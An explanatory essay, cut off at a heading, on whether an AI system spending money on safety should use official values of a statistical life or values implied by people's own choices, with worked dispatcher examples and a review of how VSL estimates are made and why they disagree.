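# Should AI Use Official Values of Life or People's Observed Choices?

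## The question and the concepts it rests on

Governments and health systems publish rates at which they trade money against the risk of death and against years of healthy life. Individuals make the same kinds of trade when they take a dangerous job for higher pay or put off buying a smoke detector, and economists can work out the rates those choices imply. The official and implied rates often differ widely. An AI system that advises people, draws up plans or spends money on somebody's behalf has to use some such rate whenever safety costs money, so the people who build and run it have to choose between official rates and those implied by people's own choices.

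An exchange rate here is the amount of one good (money, time, comfort) that somebody gives up for a unit of another (a lower risk of death, a year of healthy life). An official rate is one that a government or public body has adopted for its own decisions.

Suppose a delivery company lets an AI dispatcher run its fleet and spend a small safety budget. The dispatcher can buy better collision sensors that cost $60 per driver per year and cut each driver's risk of dying that year by 1 in 50,000. For 50,000 drivers, the sensors would cost $3 million a year and prevent one death on average, so the cost per death prevented is $3 million.

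Whether that is a good buy depends on the value placed on a life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) long used about $11.7 million per life for clean-air rules, according to the *Toolkit* (2026) from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former agency staff. Dividing that by 50,000 makes the measure worth $234 per driver, almost four times its price. But if the drivers' own choices (the bonuses for which they accept icy routes, the safety features they skip on their own cars) imply a value of $1 million per life, the measure is worth $20 to each of them, and they would rather have the $60.

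A rate of $1 million is low for the United States, though the choices of some real groups imply lower ones. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life*, a working paper, examines 430,000 US soldiers' decisions about whether to reenlist between 2002 and 2010. It estimates their average rate at $500,000 to $900,000, about a tenth of what studies of civilian jobs find.

The decision changes at $3 million per life, which is the break-even rate. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, asks its analysts for the same kind of figure, called a "switching value", in *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending. Knowing the break-even rate can spare analysts from arguing over rates that lead to the same decision. For example, the US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million per life for analyses with a base year of 2024. That rate would make the sensor worth $274 instead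 of $234, but the dispatcher would buy it either way because both values are based on rates above $3 million.

A dispatcher with no rate in its instructions still implicitly values preventing deaths. If it rejects the sensor because of its cost, it acts as though preventing a death were worth less than $3 million. Economists call the figure that would justify such a choice an implied value of a statistical life. In *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, points out that government policies that trade money against deaths also value those deaths implicitly, and that these values vary a good deal from case to case.

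### The terms, with their arithmetic

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

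EPA once proposed replacing the name "value of a statistical life" because it misleads people. A VSL is a price for small changes in risk and does not apply to large ones. A driver who would pay only $20 to remove a 1-in-50,000 risk of death has not agreed to die for $1 million. EPA suggested using dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of death, which avoids any mention of a life having a price. In that unit, the official rate is $11.70 and the drivers' rate is $1. The sensor removes 20 micro-risks a year, so its yearly benefit is worth $234 at the official rate and $20 at the drivers' rate, the same as before.

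The value of a statistical life year (VSLY) applies the same idea to one expected year of life. The simplest method divides the VSL by a person's remaining life expectancy, so a VSL of $11.7 million and 40 remaining years give $292,500 a year. Discounting at 3 percent, which makes later years count for less, raises the figure to about $500,000 because the same $11.7 million is divided by a smaller total.

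Valuing years of life instead of lives changes who gets protection. At a flat $292,500 a year, the sensor is worth $322 for a young driver with 55 years ahead and $117 for an older one with 20, whereas a single VSL gives $234 for both. EPA's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (2024) do not currently recommend converting lives to years, because the conversion assumes that every year of life has the same value, which some studies contradict.

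Health services have to count illness as well as death, so they use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life weighted by health. A weight of 1 is full health, and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. A treatment that raises the weight to 0.9 for those ten years adds 2 QALYs.

A cost-effectiveness threshold is the most that a health system will normally pay for one extra QALY. NICE, which assesses medicines for the National Health Service in England, now uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000. If the treatment above costs £60,000 more than existing care, it costs £30,000 per QALY and falls inside the range. At £90,000 more, it would cost £45,000 per QALY and fall outside. Unlike a VSL, a threshold limits what a public budget pays and need not match what patients would pay themselves. VSL, VSLY and the willingness to pay for a QALY developed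 separately, and *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* (2026) proposes to join them by deriving all three from gains in life expectancy.

An observer infers a revealed preference from what someone does. If a driver takes a route with an extra 1-in-50,000 yearly risk of death for $20 more a year, and would not have taken it for less, the choice implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $20 × 50,000, or $1 million. A stated preference comes from what people say they would choose, usually in a survey. If the same driver says they would pay $100 a year to remove that risk, their stated VSL is $5 million. The two methods can give different values for the same people, and each has known weaknesses. The OECD notes that both assume people fully understand the risks they are trading. Drivers who don't know how dangerous a route is reveal very little about how much they value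 safety by taking it.

Cost-benefit analysis adds up what everyone affected by a decision would pay for its good effects and subtracts the costs. For a fleet of 1,000 drivers, the sensor costs $60,000 a year and prevents 0.02 deaths a year, or one every fifty years. At the official rate, the benefit is $234,000 and the net gain is $174,000. At the drivers' rate, the benefit is $20,000 and the net loss is $40,000. The calculation does not account for who pays and who gains. A project passes if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

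### How far the two sources overlap

Official rates are themselves based largely on people's choices and survey answers. EPA's guidance uses 26 studies, of which 21 compare pay with danger at work and five are surveys. Their results range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars. EPA fits a curve to these results and uses its mean, $10.7 million, as the central estimate, which analysts then update for later years. The drivers' $1 million is just below the lowest result, but it comes from the same sort of evidence.

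EPA describes an ideal that would mostly remove the conflict. The best VSL for any policy would come from the people it affects and concern the specific risk it reduces. The agency uses a general figure because it lacks the time and money to run a new study for each policy. By that standard, good evidence about these drivers and this risk would be better than the general figure of $11.7 million. But a record of which bonuses drivers accepted is weak evidence if they had few other jobs to choose from or did not know the risk.

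The dispute is often between a population average and the values of one person or group. HM Treasury bases its values on averages from representative samples, and an average can suit a country as a whole even if it is wrong for nearly everyone in it. In other cases the dispute is between settings. Workers have more choice about taking a dangerous job than residents have about breathing dirty air, so a value derived from one setting may not fit the other. The local figure is not always lower than the official one. The OECD describes a survey of Kuwaiti citizens that produced VSLs of $18 million to $32 million, two to three times the values used in the United States. An AI system that applied $11.7 million to drivers with values like these would buy too little safety.

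But part of an official rate comes from policy judgments rather than from anyone's behavior. Richer people pay more to avoid risk, and EPA's scientific advisers accepted this as a reason to raise the VSL as a country grows richer, but rejected it as a reason to give richer people a higher VSL than poorer people today. The evidence about income is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from a judgment about equal treatment. The threshold in England is also a decision about public spending. The government chose to raise it, and NICE holds that this is the government's choice to make in a tax-funded service. Better data about individuals cannot replace an official rate that includes such a judgment, because the judgment was partly to set individual differences aside.

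### What deferring to a number can mean

An AI system defers to a source when it uses the source's number instead of its own estimate, and this deference can be more or less strict.

An official rate can serve as a default that applies until somebody gives a good reason to depart from it. EPA calls its VSL "default guidance", and OECD offers its figures as a starting point that analysts should adjust to the country and the policy. A dispatcher that used the official rate as a default would start from $11.7 million and drop it if the drivers, once they knew the risk and the price, asked for the $60 in their pay.

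The dispatcher could instead treat the official rate as evidence and weigh it against its other evidence. If it takes a weighted average of $11.7 million and $1 million, it buys the sensor whenever the official figure gets more than about 19 percent of the weight, because the average then exceeds $3 million. Under this kind of deference, the decision depends on the weights, which somebody has to defend. A default is easier to inspect because anyone can see whether the system used the official number or departed from it.

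A binding rule leaves no such room. In Norway, Finansdepartementet's *Prinsipper og krav ved utarbeidelse av samfunnsøkonomiske analyser mv* (2014), a finance ministry circular, sets requirements that state cost-benefit analyses must follow. A later circular in the series fixes the VSL, which Hirsch (2023) gives as 54.5 million kroner at 2023 prices. In England, NICE could not raise its threshold until the health secretary directed it to. But a rule that binds an agency can still leave discretion to its committees. Bean, Monteil and Hewitt point out in *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds* that the English threshold is a range, and that NICE's committees may settle on any acceptable cost per QALY within it.

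A rule about which number to use in the analysis also doesn't determine the decision. EPA calls cost-benefit analysis one of many inputs, along with ethics, law and what is practical to enforce. HM Treasury tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a cutoff. An AI system could be required to report the sensor's value using $11.7 million per life and still be free to recommend something other than what the analysis supports.

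### Whose money and whose risk

How much deference makes sense depends on the job the AI system is doing, and the fleet example can be told in three ways.

Suppose the AI system advises one driver, who asks whether to spend $60 of their own money on the sensor. The driver would pay for it, bears most of the risk, and can answer questions. Official VSLs were not made for this situation. Hirsch says one can be used to value a lower risk of accidents only if a large number of people each face a small risk and nobody knows beforehand who will be hurt. HM Treasury likewise does not intend its values for emergencies or rescues. The national average is a useful comparison for a single driver, but the adviser would learn more by explaining that the sensor removes a 1-in-50,000 risk and asking what that is worth to the driver. However, a sensor that prevents collisions also protects people in other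 cars, who are not part of the conversation.

In the original example, the AI system acts for a company. The company spends its money on the drivers' safety, so "people's observed choices" could refer to the company's choices or the drivers'. If the company turned down a measure last year that cost $2 million per death prevented, that choice implies a VSL below $2 million. An AI dispatcher that learned its VSL from company records would refuse the sensor, following the preferences of the company rather than those of the drivers who face the danger. It also matters where the $60 comes from. If the company takes it out of wages, drivers who value the sensor at $20 are worse off. If it comes out of profit, those drivers gain a little and the owners pay.

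Finally, a transport ministry might use the system to analyze a rule that would put the sensor in every delivery van in the country. No one can ask each of the hundreds of thousands of drivers, and the ministry's guidance already tells its human analysts which VSL to use. The AI system has little to choose as long as that guidance stands, but guidance can change. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its air rules prevent, while still counting what the rules cost industry. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, argue that analysis of this kind tilts decisions toward rules that are too weak. An AI system working for the agency would then have to decide whether deferring to the agency's official values also means assigning no money value where the agency assigns none.

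## How a value of statistical life is estimated, and why estimates disagree

The delivery drivers' $1 million and EPA's $11.7 million are estimates of the same quantity, which economists define with a short formula. Someone who buys safety gives up money for a better chance of being alive. Their gain is the size of the cut in risk times the difference in well-being between being alive and being dead. Their loss is the sum they pay times the well-being that each dollar would have brought them. The most they will pay is the sum at which the gain and the loss are equal, and dividing that sum by the size of the cut gives the VSL:

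VSL = [U(alive) − U(dead)] ÷ [(1 − p) × M(alive) + p × M(dead)]

U is well-being, or utility, in each state, M is the extra utility from one more dollar, and p is the person's risk of death before the purchase. M(dead) need not be zero, because many people care about what they leave to their families. The denominator is the expected marginal utility of money, which is the extra utility from one more dollar averaged over the chances of living and dying.

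Suppose one driver's utility is 100 units higher alive than dead, and an extra dollar adds 0.00001 units. Their VSL is about $10 million, so they would pay about $200 for the collision sensor that removes a 1-in-50,000 risk. Another driver is twice as rich, and an extra dollar adds half as much to their utility. If being alive is also worth 100 units to them, their VSL is about $20 million. The poorer driver can want to live just as much and still have half the VSL, because they need the money more. The richer driver may also have a more comfortable life to lose, which would raise their VSL further.

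How fast the VSL rises with income depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure the VSL's response with an income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. The OECD chapter *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* describes a survey that Hammitt and colleagues ran twice in China, 11 years apart. The estimated VSL grew 25-fold between the two surveys. Income growth explains the whole increase only if the elasticity is about 3, which is high compared with other studies.

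A higher starting risk also raises the VSL, because money is less useful to someone who is less likely to live to spend it. The effect is negligible at everyday risks. Even if money had no value after death, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would raise the VSL by only 0.1 percent compared with no risk, while a 50 percent risk would double it.

### From pay to a value of life

Researchers can't observe utility directly, so they study situations where people trade money against danger. In the United States, they have mostly studied jobs. In the standard model, which Thaler and Rosen published in 1976, workers differ in how much they mind danger, and employers differ in how much safety costs them. Employers who find safety expensive offer higher pay instead, and the workers who mind danger least take those jobs. Each worker ends up in a job where the extra pay for slightly more risk equals the least they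 would accept for it.

To find that extra pay, researchers estimate an equation. Dorman and Boden, two critics of the method, set out its usual form in EPI's *Risk without reward*, a paper from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank:

ln(wage) = α + βX + γr + ε

A researcher starts with a large survey of workers' pay and personal characteristics. The survey does not record how dangerous each job is, so the researcher estimates each worker's risk, r, by dividing the number of deaths in the worker's occupation and industry by the number of people employed there. The controls, X, such as age, education, experience, race, sex, marriage and union membership, are meant to ensure that the researcher compares similar workers. The error term, ε, covers everything else that affects pay. The researcher wants to estimate γ, the proportional change in pay that goes with one more unit of risk.

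Suppose the researcher measures risk in deaths per 100,000 workers a year and finds that γ is 0.002. A worker on $50,000 a year then earns 0.2 percent more, or $100, for each extra death per 100,000. Across 100,000 such workers, employers pay an extra $10 million a year and one more worker dies, so the VSL is $10 million. W. Kip Viscusi, the economist most closely associated with the method, got $9.9 million from a regression of this kind in 2013.

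A small error in γ changes the VSL a great deal. If γ were 0.001, the same job would pay an extra $200 instead of $400, and the VSL would be $5 million. Schooling, location and luck can all change a worker's pay by far more than $200, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the controls remove their influence.

The US Army study's much lower figure comes from soldiers' reenlistment decisions rather than wages. According to *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life*, an extra $1,000 in the bonus for a four-year term raised the share of soldiers who reenlisted by 0.46 percentage points. One more expected death per 1,000 soldiers over the four years lowered that share by about 0.26 points. Raising the bonus by about $565 would therefore offset an extra 1-in-1,000 risk of death, and $565 times 1,000 gives a VSL of $565,000.

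### Purchases and survey answers

A consumer purchase usually gives only a limit on the buyer's VSL. If a safety feature costs $500 and cuts the buyer's risk of death by 1 in 20,000 over the life of a car, people who buy it for that reason have a VSL of at least $10 million. People who know about the risk and decline the feature have a lower one. With enough buyers and enough variation in prices, researchers can estimate the values in between. Rohlfs and colleagues used changes in US airbag rules and found a median VSL of $10.6 million to $13.0 million, as *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* notes. Safety products can also be uncomfortable or take time to use. A researcher who counts only the price of a bicycle helmet will underestimate the VSL of people who wear one despite strongly disliking it.

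People also buy medical care to stay alive. To estimate how much an extra dollar of care lowers the risk of dying, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha (2024), in *The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors*, linked survey answers from 22,206 Americans over 66 to federal records of their medical spending and deaths. Sick people spend more on care and also die sooner, so simply comparing spending with deaths would be misleading. The researchers therefore used differences in the supply of care between places, which they measured from the spending of people who moved. Two equally ill people in different cities have different treatment options, so they spend different amounts for reasons unrelated to their health.

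Ketcham and colleagues estimated a mean VSL of just under $1 million at age 67, which fell almost steadily with age. People aged 67 who called their health excellent had a mean just under $2 million, compared with $0.6 million for those in good health. The estimates are imprecise, but even the upper limit for people in their late sixties, about $5 million, is well below the $10 million to $15 million that analysts usually take from wage studies. Allowing for help with decisions and poor understanding of insurance, which might distort the result, changed the estimates by less than 10 percent on average.

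Ashenfelter and Greenstone applied similar reasoning to US states that raised their speed limits, which saved drivers time but caused more deaths. They argued that these states must have valued the hours saved more than the lives lost, so the value of the time saved per extra death is an upper bound on the public's VSL. If a higher limit saved 50,000 hours for each extra death and an hour was worth $20, the bound would be $1 million. The statistician Andrew Gelman criticized this argument in the discussion under a January 2026 blog post, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*. He doubts that a policy negotiated in a legislature reveals what the public prefers, and notes that the 55 mph limit was introduced in the 1970s to save fuel. States that later raised it may not have been weighing hours against lives.

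Surveys can cover any risk and include people who have no job. In contingent valuation, the interviewer describes a cut in risk and asks what the respondent would pay for it. In a choice experiment, respondents choose between options that differ in price and risk, and the researcher infers from their choices how much they would pay to reduce the risk. Both methods require people to think about very small probabilities, which many find hard. If respondents offer $100 for a cut of 1 in 10,000 and also $100 for a cut of 2 in 10,000, the first answer implies a VSL of $1 million and the second $500,000.

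Researchers therefore use a scope test, which checks whether people offer to pay more for a larger cut in risk. In the OECD data, the mean VSL was $6.0 million in surveys that reported such a test and $3.7 million in those that did not. Surveys that used a visual aid to explain the risk also produced higher values, $5.8 million against $3.9 million. These comparisons do not control for country or respondents' income, so better questionnaires may not be the cause of the higher values.

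### How widely the estimates vary

The largest collection of results is the OECD's. Its researchers searched for studies published from 2009 to early 2024, found 1,561 records and kept 156 studies, as the OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL* explains. They used only these newer studies for their main averages, on the grounds that methods have improved and that recent choices are a better guide to current preferences. Their statistical model gives less weight to imprecise estimates. It also allows for real differences between studies and between methods, instead of treating every departure from the average as chance. The OECD results, in millions of 2022 dollars, are:

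| Where the studies took place | Mean VSL | 95% confidence interval | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.2 | 5.4 to 8.9 | 38 |
| European Union | 7.6 | 6.4 to 8.9 | 36 |
| All high-income countries | 7.1 | 5.7 to 8.6 | 113 |
| Low- and middle-income countries | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.5 | 43 |
| All countries | 5.5 | 3.7 to 7.2 | 156 |

The OECD calls these means preliminary and advises against using them in policy without further adjustment. The intervals also make the results look more consistent than they are, because they describe uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual results. Across the OECD's database of 3,963 estimates from 276 studies, old and new, the mean is $7.8 million, the median is $5.0 million and the standard deviation is $9.0 million. These figures exclude extreme values. Only 1.4 percent of the newer survey estimates were extreme, but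 including them would have raised the simple mean for those surveys from $7.3 million to $60 million.

Income probably accounts for most of the gap in VSL between rich and poor countries. Average income per person in the European Union is roughly 4 to 13 times that of the poorer countries in the sample, and the EU's mean VSL is about 8 times as high as theirs. The formula implies a similar ratio if the value of a dollar to a person falls in proportion to income.

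Estimates also differ widely by method. Wage studies average $8.4 million, choice experiments $6.5 million, contingent valuation $4.2 million, and consumer purchases $3.5 million. The highest and lowest averages both come from studies of behavior, so averaging those studies together obscures a disagreement. The similar means of newer studies of behavior ($5.7 million) and newer surveys ($5.1 million) are therefore weaker evidence that the two approaches agree than the OECD suggests. The OECD does not know why purchases give lower values than wages. Purchase studies are also scarce, at 9 of the 55 newer studies of behavior, so their mean is uncertain.

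Estimates per year of life differ even more. In his latest work, Viscusi uses US labor market data and a 3 percent discount rate to estimate the value of a statistical life year at $600,000 to $800,000 (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*). Ketcham and colleagues estimate it at about $70,000 for people in their late sixties and $20,000 for those in their early nineties. Older people's shorter remaining lives cannot explain the tenfold gap between Viscusi's estimate and the one for people in their late sixties, because both are values per year. Uncertainty might explain part of it, since Ketcham and colleagues' range for that age group extends to $400,000.

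The discount rate also explains some of the disagreement between VSLY estimates. In the earlier example of a VSL of $11.7 million and 40 remaining years, raising the rate from 3 to 10 percent increases the value of each year from about $500,000 to about $1.2 million. Viscusi finds the same pattern in the wage data and argues that leaving out discounting greatly understates the value of a life year.

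### What else differs between jobs

If dangerous jobs differ from safer ones in ways the controls miss, a wage equation attributes the resulting differences in pay to danger. Many dangerous jobs are also dirty, remote or exhausting. If part of the $400 compensates for the dirt, the VSL is too high. It is also too high if dangerous workplaces tend to belong to employers that pay everyone well because they have little competition or a strong union. Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, added information about each worker's industry to an equation based on a 1982 household survey. The estimated premium for risk changed dramatically, and for non-union workers it was probably negative, meaning that riskier jobs paid less.

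Unmeasured differences between workers can bias a VSL estimate in either direction. Highly capable people can get jobs that are both well paid and safe, so if a survey does not measure ability, safe work will look well paid and the estimate will be too low. But some workers are skilled at avoiding accidents. They can take a job that is dangerous on average, collect the extra pay and face less risk than the official figure suggests, which makes the estimate too high. *How Unobservable Productivity Biases the Value of a Statistical Life* compares changes in pay with changes in risk for the same workers over five waves of a survey, which removes the effect of any fixed talent. The estimated VSL fell, which supports the safety-skill explanation. The paper's basic estimates ranged from $5.3 million to $6.7 million.

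Following the same people over time creates another problem, because most of them change their level of risk by changing jobs. People tend to move when they find something better, and the better job may be both safer and better paid. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, describes it as a general lesson of the research that following workers over time dealt with hidden ability but drew attention to biases from job searching and job changes.

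Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, used records of every job in Brazil from 2003 to 2010 to examine the downward bias in unusual detail. The standard method of following workers made the bias worse. They avoided this by also accounting for which establishment each person worked in. If a worker leaves a dangerous, low-paying firm for a safe, high-paying one, their method doesn't count the general difference in pay between the two firms as pay for danger.

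The same bias can arise even when nobody changes jobs. Sullivan and To (2013), in *Job Dispersion and Compensating Wage Differentials*, note that some jobs are better than others for the same worker. Comparing people who were lucky in their job search with people who were not can hide the extra pay that either group would demand for more risk. Unemployment has a related effect, because employers can offer less for dangerous work when turning it down may mean having no job. Bender and Mridha, in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials*, find that ignoring local unemployment lowers the measured premium for injury risk, sometimes by a lot.

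Because some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, analysts cannot correct an old wage study's estimate by adjusting it by a standard percentage. They would need to know which kinds of workers and employers the study compared.

### Who takes the risk, and what they know about it

People who mind danger less are more likely to take dangerous jobs, so studies of those jobs tend to find a lower VSL than the general public has. For example, *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* estimates that, at an expected death rate of 8 per 1,000 over four years, men in Army combat occupations had a VSL of $370,000, while men in other Army occupations had a VSL of $2.8 million. Both groups had already volunteered for military service, so the difference between soldiers and people who would never enlist could be even larger.

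*Economic Cost of Conscription* looks at a broader group, young American men during the Vietnam War, some of whom went to college or volunteered in response to the draft. It reports an upper bound on the VSL of $7 million to $12 million. The result is an upper bound because men had reasons besides the risk of death to avoid the draft. The VSL could therefore be much lower, even as low as the volunteers' figure.

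A person's VSL can also depend on how much danger they already face. Among men in combat jobs, the Army study found a VSL of $180,000 at a four-year death rate of 1 per 1,000 and $2.02 million at 24 per 1,000. Under the formula, the higher chance of dying should raise the VSL by only about 2 percent, and somewhat more because bonuses make soldiers richer. Something else must explain the elevenfold increase, perhaps that soldiers hardly think about a small risk but take a large one very seriously.

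Lavetti (2020), in *The Estimation of Compensating Wage Differentials*, found the opposite pattern among fishing deckhands in the Bering Sea off Alaska, whose aversion to additional risk fell as the risk rose. If that is right, workers would pay more for the next safety improvement after a dangerous workplace becomes somewhat safer. No single VSL describes either group well, and the two studies imply opposite corrections for someone who applies an average figure to very dangerous work.

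The cause of death may also matter. *Valuing Risk Reductions* (2011) separates deaths at work in the United States by cause and finds that workers' pay responds differently to the risk of homicide than to other fatal risks. A single death rate that combines murders of shop clerks with falls from scaffolding would not show this difference.

Mistaken beliefs about risk can distort the estimate even when the pay data are perfect. Suppose a job adds a 1-in-25,000 risk of death, but workers think it adds only 1 in 50,000 and accept it for an extra $200. Their VSL is $10 million based on the risk they perceive, but a researcher who uses the true death rate will calculate $5 million. If workers overestimate the risk, the researcher's estimate will be too high.

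Dorman and Boden think workers often underestimate danger. Employers have reasons to hide hazards, and people who have to keep a frightening job may cope by refusing to think about the danger. This explanation is less convincing for soldiers' low VSLs, because the Army publicized its deaths and 61 percent of the soldiers in the sample had deployed to a combat zone.

Researchers can also mismeasure the risk. US wage studies usually count fatal injuries but leave out deaths from work-related disease, which EPI estimates are 5 to 13 times as common. If the diseases were concentrated in the same jobs as the injuries, and workers' extra pay covered both, the true VSL would be about a tenth of the published figure. However, workers who do not know that a chemical is killing them cannot ask for extra pay because of it. Their pay then reflects only the risk of injury, and counting only injuries gives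 the better estimate of what they will accept for a risk they know about.

### Results that go unpublished

Some wage equations produce a negative VSL, which few economists believe. A researcher who gets one may try other controls until the number looks sensible, or give up on the paper. An implausibly high estimate may arouse less suspicion. If enough researchers and journals behave this way, the average published VSL will be too high even if each published calculation is correct.

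To look for missing results, statisticians compare each estimate with its standard error, a measure of its precision. If no results are missing, imprecise estimates should vary more than precise ones but scatter evenly around the same average. If the imprecise estimates are mostly high, low ones have probably gone missing. Statisticians can then estimate the average that perfectly precise studies would give. According to the OECD, Doucouliagos and colleagues cut the mean from wage studies by 70 to 80 percent with this approach, and Masterman and Viscusi cut the mean from surveys by 90 percent. Cuts of 70 to 90 percent would lower the US mean of $7.2 million to between $0.7 million and $2.2 million.

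The OECD made no such correction, and some of its reasons are strong. The correction assumes that an estimate's size and its standard error are unrelated unless someone has selected the results. But VSLs are higher in rich countries than in poor ones, and their standard errors in dollars can be larger too, which produces a similar pattern without any selection. Many surveys also rule out negative answers by design, so their absence does not show that anyone suppressed them.

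The OECD also says it knows of no official guidance that corrects for publication bias. This is a weaker reason, because it shows only that agencies have not dealt with the problem. The OECD did include working papers and theses in its search, and it kept a few negative estimates. Restricting the data to journal articles raised the mean for all countries slightly, from $5.5 million to $5.9 million, which suggests that journals are not rejecting large numbers of low estimates. But the comparison does not show how many calculations researchers discarded before writing anything up, which can affect working papers as much as journal articles. The corrections of 70 to 90 percent are therefore too uncertain to apply mechanically, but large enough to cast doubt on any average that ignores them.

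### Whether dangerous work pays more at all

In EPI's paper, Dorman and Boden make the more basic argument that workers receive no reliable premium for danger, so there is nothing from which to calculate a VSL. The standard model assumes that workers can easily leave for an equally good job. In real labor markets, people search for work, face unemployment and accept what they can get. Lang and Majumdar showed mathematically in 2004 that when workers have to search, they are fully compensated for danger only in a special case. A job can pay less and be more dangerous than another the same person could do, and competition won't necessarily eliminate it.

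Differences among workers support this objection. A 2003 study by Viscusi found that the percentage increase in pay associated with fatal risk was not quite 60 percent as large for Black workers as for white workers. A later study by Viscusi and Marquiss found a positive premium for workers born in the United States and a negative one for Mexican immigrants. Nine out of ten US studies that looked at unions found higher premiums for union members. Dorman and Boden think it far more likely that Mexican immigrants lack the bargaining power to demand compensation than that these workers enjoy danger, a conclusion they consider absurd.

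Differences by income are harder to interpret. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak found that the percentage premium for risk was almost 50 percent higher among the best-paid quarter of workers than among the worst-paid quarter. They concluded that people want more safety as they become richer, in line with the formula. Dorman and Boden concluded that better-paid workers have better jobs, which also compensate them more fully for danger. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so wage data alone cannot show which is right.

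Dorman and Boden also note that economists have had little success in finding extra pay for other unpleasant features of work, such as inflexible hours. They find it suspicious that danger would be an exception. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it cannot replace a direct test, which newer studies come closer to providing.

In *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job*, Lee and Taylor (2017) used surprise visits by US government safety inspectors to compare similar factories whose safety differed by chance. Between 1987 and 1997, the inspectors chose factories at random within dangerous industries, taking into account their size, state and recent inspection history. Factories had to correct most violations within 30 days. Inspections cut the risk of death by about half, and production workers' wages fell by 2 to 3 percent compared with wages elsewhere.

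A rough calculation shows how this becomes a VSL. The industries that the inspectors targeted had about 28 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, so halving the risk saves one life a year for about every 7,200 workers. If those workers earned $40,000 a year each and lost 2.5 percent of it, they gave up $1,000 each, or $7.2 million per life saved. Lee and Taylor estimated $6 million to $8 million from wages alone. When they added benefits such as insurance, which account for as much as 35 percent of the compensation for risk, their estimate rose to $8 million to $10 million.

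Lavetti's fishing study deals with hidden differences by comparing the same deckhand on the same boat at times when weather and policy changes made the work more or less deadly. The worker's skill and the owner's general level of pay therefore can't explain differences in wages between those times. Lavetti measured the extra pay for danger, but also found that common ways of estimating the VSL gave biased results in this setting, which supports some of the critics' complaints about method.

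Dorman responded to both studies in January 2026, in the comments under *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*. Dorman objected to the fishing study because bad weather makes the work miserable as well as deadly, so part of the extra pay may be for the misery. But Dorman would not be surprised if fishing did pay a real premium for danger, since everyone knows the work is dangerous and capable deckhands are probably hard to find. Dorman had not yet read the inspection study closely, but wanted to know which workers' wages fell and to see case studies of factories where an inspection led to safer work and then to lower pay.

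These are good questions, but they do not explain why wages fell in randomly chosen factories. A more serious concern is that inspections may have lowered wages for reasons other than a lower risk of death. A factory that has to pay for repairs might hold down wages to recover the cost. If inspections also prevented nonfatal injuries, part of the fall in wages could be due to that. Either effect would make the estimated VSL too high, though neither gives much reason to think that the true premium is zero.

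The better-designed studies give good reason to think that dangerous work sometimes earns extra pay. But they cover US factories in the late 1980s and 1990s and fishing boats off Alaska, and they do not show that immigrants or nonunion workers elsewhere get the same premium. If an AI dispatcher calculated a VSL from the pay of the Mexican immigrants in Viscusi and Marquiss's data, it would get a negative number and treat a safer route as something those workers would pay to avoid.

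## How governments set and change the official value of a statistical life

Government analysts need a VSL figure to appraise a rule, even though studies disagree about what it should be. Agencies set the figure by choosing which studies to count, pooling the results, updating the pooled estimate for prices and incomes, and issuing guidance for their analysts to use it. A choice at any of these steps can change the figure by millions of dollars.

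### From old studies to one number

EPA's central estimate, $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, is based on 26 estimates from a 1997 report to Congress. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists them all. The studies appeared between 1974 and 1991, so the newest is 35 years old. Some of the estimates are for other countries. One 1991 paper supplies three of the 26: $1.3 million for the United States, $7.4 million for Australia and $17.0 million for Japan.

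EPA fits the 26 estimates with a Weibull distribution, which suits quantities with no negative values and a few very high ones. The curve's mean is almost the same as the simple average, and a few high estimates strongly affect both. Without the four estimates above $20 million, the average falls to $8.2 million. The median of all 26 is $8.6 million. A mean is the right choice when people differ in what they would pay, because cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's payments. But the estimates also differ because of method and error, and an estimate that is too high by mistake raises the mean even though nobody is willing to pay more.

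EPA then adjusts for inflation, which turned $4.8 million in 1990 dollars into $10.7 million in 2022 dollars without changing the real value. Adjusting for income growth does change the real value, and EPA's analysts have used income elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0 to do this. If real incomes rise by 30 percent, a VSL of $10.7 million becomes $10.9 million, $11.9 million or $13.9 million, depending on the elasticity.

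EPA concedes that the studies behind its figure are dated, that they may reflect obsolete preferences about risk and income, and that many of the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error. It has been trying to replace them for years. It sent its outside scientific advisers a white paper in 2010, and EPA (2016) set criteria for selecting newer studies and pooled those that met them. The advisers responded with recommendations in 2017. The 2024 guidelines still kept the old figure, on the grounds that consistently using one peer-reviewed number is better than adopting an unreviewed replacement. Peer review makes it harder for officials to change the number arbitrarily, but it has also kept in use a number that the agency considers out of date.

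### What other departments use

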